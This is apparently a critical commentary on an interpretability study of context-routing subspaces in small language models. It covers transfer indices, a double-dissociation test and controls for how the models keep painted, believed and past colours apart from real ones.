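transfer index = (rate on other kinds − random floor) / (rate on its own kind − random floor)

The floor is the success rate of a random subspace of the same size, which was between 28% and 38%. In Qwen, transferred subspaces succeeded about 83% of the time and the published figures imply a floor of about 37%, so the index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73.

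| Model | Layer of the swap | Layers that write the colors to the output | Success on other kinds | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34 of 36 | 31–33 | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 19 of 32 | 16–20 | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 13 of 22 | 19–21 | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to call the mechanism shared if the index reached 0.7. All three averages met that threshold, but Qwen and Falcon3 each had at least one run below it. These subspaces had eight directions. With four, the indices were 0.79, 0.82 and 0.71, so the transfer doesn't depend on a large subspace.

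The transfer matrix covers five of the nine kinds. In Qwen, the subspaces worked nearly as well on other kinds as on their own, except those trained on paintings, which transferred less well in all three models. In 81% to 90% of cases, a subspace trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, which were not among the original nine kinds.

### What the added checks cover

Most of the added checks test what a probe can decode, not what the subspace controls. In the clause-order check, the probe for the alternative color stayed at least 15 points above chance even when that color was not the most recent one. The paper also lists a test that varies clause order and the question's context independently, which would separate "the painting" from "the second clause", but reports no separate result for it.

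With four different wordings for each kind of context, accuracy for the alternative color fell from 89–95% to 69–84%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. In causal tests, a subspace trained on "In the painting" also worked in 98–100% of cases when the text used "shows", "depicts" or "according to" instead.

In texts about two objects, a probe that distinguished the painting from reality at the word "cup" was also 88% to 100% accurate at the word "bowl". A similar probe for movies and reality transferred among properties such as hair, wealth and size, with 83% accuracy in Qwen and 89% in Pythia. These results count against a code tied to one object or to color words. But the phrases that introduce the contexts appear in both the training and test texts, so a probe that detected those phrases might be just as accurate.

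### Changing the report or the conclusion

Another check was for a double dissociation, a pattern neuropsychologists use to argue that two abilities are separate. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example: damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

Steele and colleagues gave the models an object with one color and a sorting rule. Blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the color the model reports and another to change the person it names. The table shows how often each subspace changed each answer:

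| Model | Subspace trained on | Changes the reported color | Changes the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Color | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3 | Color | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3 | Person | 29% | 100% |

(Pythia couldn't apply the rule. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers tried only this one rule.)

Such a result can rule out explanations that transfer alone cannot. If swapping a subspace disturbed the model's output in general, it would transfer to every context, so success in each new one would add little evidence. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that no single process can explain a double dissociation if both measures rise with it. If the two subspaces differed only in the strength of their effect, the stronger one would change both answers more often. Instead, the color subspace changes the reported color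 more often, and the person subspace changes the person more often. The argument also applies to Falcon3, despite the 49%, because each subspace still has the larger effect on its own answer.

*Systemic neuropsychology* notes that distributed networks can also produce a double dissociation, so finding one doesn't prove that there are two separate modules. Steele and colleagues take theirs to mean that the value a model reports is separate from the value it reasons with. A simpler possibility is that one subspace affects color words and the other affects names. This is especially plausible at layer 34, where little processing remains. In Falcon3, where the swap comes much earlier, changing the color often changed the conclusion too. Testing a rule whose conclusions are also colors, such as "blue cups go in the red box", would help distinguish these explanations.

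This experiment also had only one context per text. It shows that the swaps can have specific effects, but it can't show whether paintings and beliefs share a subspace.

### Selecting a context or carrying a color

Steele and colleagues call the shared subspace a router, meaning that it selects a context and the model then looks up the color that the current text gives for that context. But in the main swaps, the color in the source text was apparently also the answer that counted as a success. The researchers attribute the 58% for random directions to this color leaking through. A subspace that represented the color itself would pass the same test, and it would transfer because green is the same color in a painting and in a belief. Four colors differ along at most three directions, so a four-dimensional subspace has enough room for them.

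The researchers' companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), measures how well such a subspace transfers. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, they trained subspaces to change either what a character believes about an object's color or what the color really is. Each subspace carried the color from the source text, and its effect on the question it wasn't trained on averaged 87% to 95% of its effect on the one it was. The researchers call this kind of subspace a value slot and distinguish it from the router. Its transfer scores are at least as high as most of those in the main paper, so a high transfer index doesn't distinguish a router from a value slot.

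Two details of the main paper add to this worry. In Qwen, the swap comes after the attention heads in layers 31 to 33 have written the colors to the output, so the activation probably already contains the color that the model is about to name. In Falcon3, the swap comes six layers before that writing starts, so closeness to the output can't explain its index of 0.71. (A middle layer can still represent a color, however.)

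Pythia has the highest index, but it did no better than chance when asked for an object's color in one of several contexts. It did slightly better in a test with two objects and two contexts, scoring 45% where guessing would give 25%. If the index measured how well a model selects contexts, we would expect Pythia to have the lowest index.

The most relevant control uses a source text with a different color. Suppose the source describes a painting of something brown, and the current text describes a painting of a green cup. Carrying the color over would produce "brown", while selecting the context would produce "green". In Qwen2.5-3B and two larger Qwen models, the answer changed to the current text's color, and the source's color appeared in at most 13% of cases. These models therefore have a subspace that selects between a painting and reality. But the researchers report this control only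 for that pair, so it doesn't show whether the subspaces that transferred between kinds of context work the same way.

The same control succeeded for belief in three model families in the companion paper. Deleting the belief router reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, while deleting a random subspace of the same size changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the model normally uses that subspace. One control failed, because a belief source sometimes disrupted Qwen's answer even when the question already asked about a belief. Steele and colleagues suggest that the source texts produce slightly unnatural activations.

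### Taking the other value

The subspace might also encode only "take the other value" rather than a choice among contexts, since every text in the transfer tests contrasts reality with a single alternative. That signal should work in both directions, from reality to the alternative and back. However, the routers for paintings and for reality had almost no effect when used in place of each other, and those for belief and reality reached at most 28%. These results count against a simple switch, but they are compatible with one signal for "real" and another for "not real".

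Testing that possibility requires a text with two contexts, neither of them real. Steele and colleagues came close with combined contexts. One set of texts contrasted a character's past and present beliefs, and another described a painting of a photograph. Steele's *Mental Spaces Corpus* (2026), a public set of similar texts, gives three colors in the nested pictures so that the task "cannot be reduced to a binary frame choice".

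The routers didn't transfer in these tests. The router for past beliefs had no effect on present beliefs, nor did the router for present beliefs affect past ones, and the results for nested pictures were nearly the same. Steele and colleagues conclude that a model creates a new router when it combines contexts. Ordinary contexts may also have separate routers, and seem to share one only when the text doesn't require the model to tell them apart.

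The way the researchers trained the routers makes it hard to choose between these explanations. A subspace trained to distinguish past from present belief will tend to leave out what the two share, just as the pain decoder trained against rejection did. The researchers acknowledge that their method isolates the difference by construction. They also ran these tests on larger models, most of them instruction-tuned, so the results may not apply to the three small models.

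Even a confirmed router could be a shared variable that different mechanisms set. The companion paper gives an example for the value slot. A text can state a character's belief, or the model may have to infer it from what the character saw. Changing what the character saw changed the inferred belief about 99% of the time, whereas information about what the character saw left a stated belief unchanged in at least 95% of cases. Yet in the base models, a subspace trained on either kind of belief controlled the other at 74% to 97% of its own range.

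### Two alternatives in one text

Steele and colleagues did not test two ordinary alternatives side by side, such as a painting and a belief about the same cup, and they leave open whether such contexts have separate routers. An experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) is a good template for that test. They studied how a language model finds the right item in a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They took activations from a question about Ann in a second list, where she came second and loved pie, and put them into a question about Tim in the first list. If the activations represent a position, the answer should be "jam". If they represent Ann, it should be "ale", and if they point directly to the answer, it should be "pie".

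Similarly, a text could say that the cup is blue in reality and green in the painting, and that Anna believes it is red. The researchers could then apply a subspace trained only on the past, using sources in which a bowl is brown:

| What the subspace represents | Source: a painting of the bowl | Source: a belief about the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| The color | Brown | Brown |
| "Not real" | Green or red | Green or red, in the same proportions |
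| The kind of context | Green | Red |

Randomizing the order of the three sentences would also reveal a subspace that represents position. Qwen2.5-3B should be able to do the task, since it answered at least 85% of questions correctly with up to four contexts in one text. The answers might not all fall in one row. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in lists of 20 groups, position alone explained only about 20% of the answers for groups near the middle, and that the models combined all three ways of finding an item.
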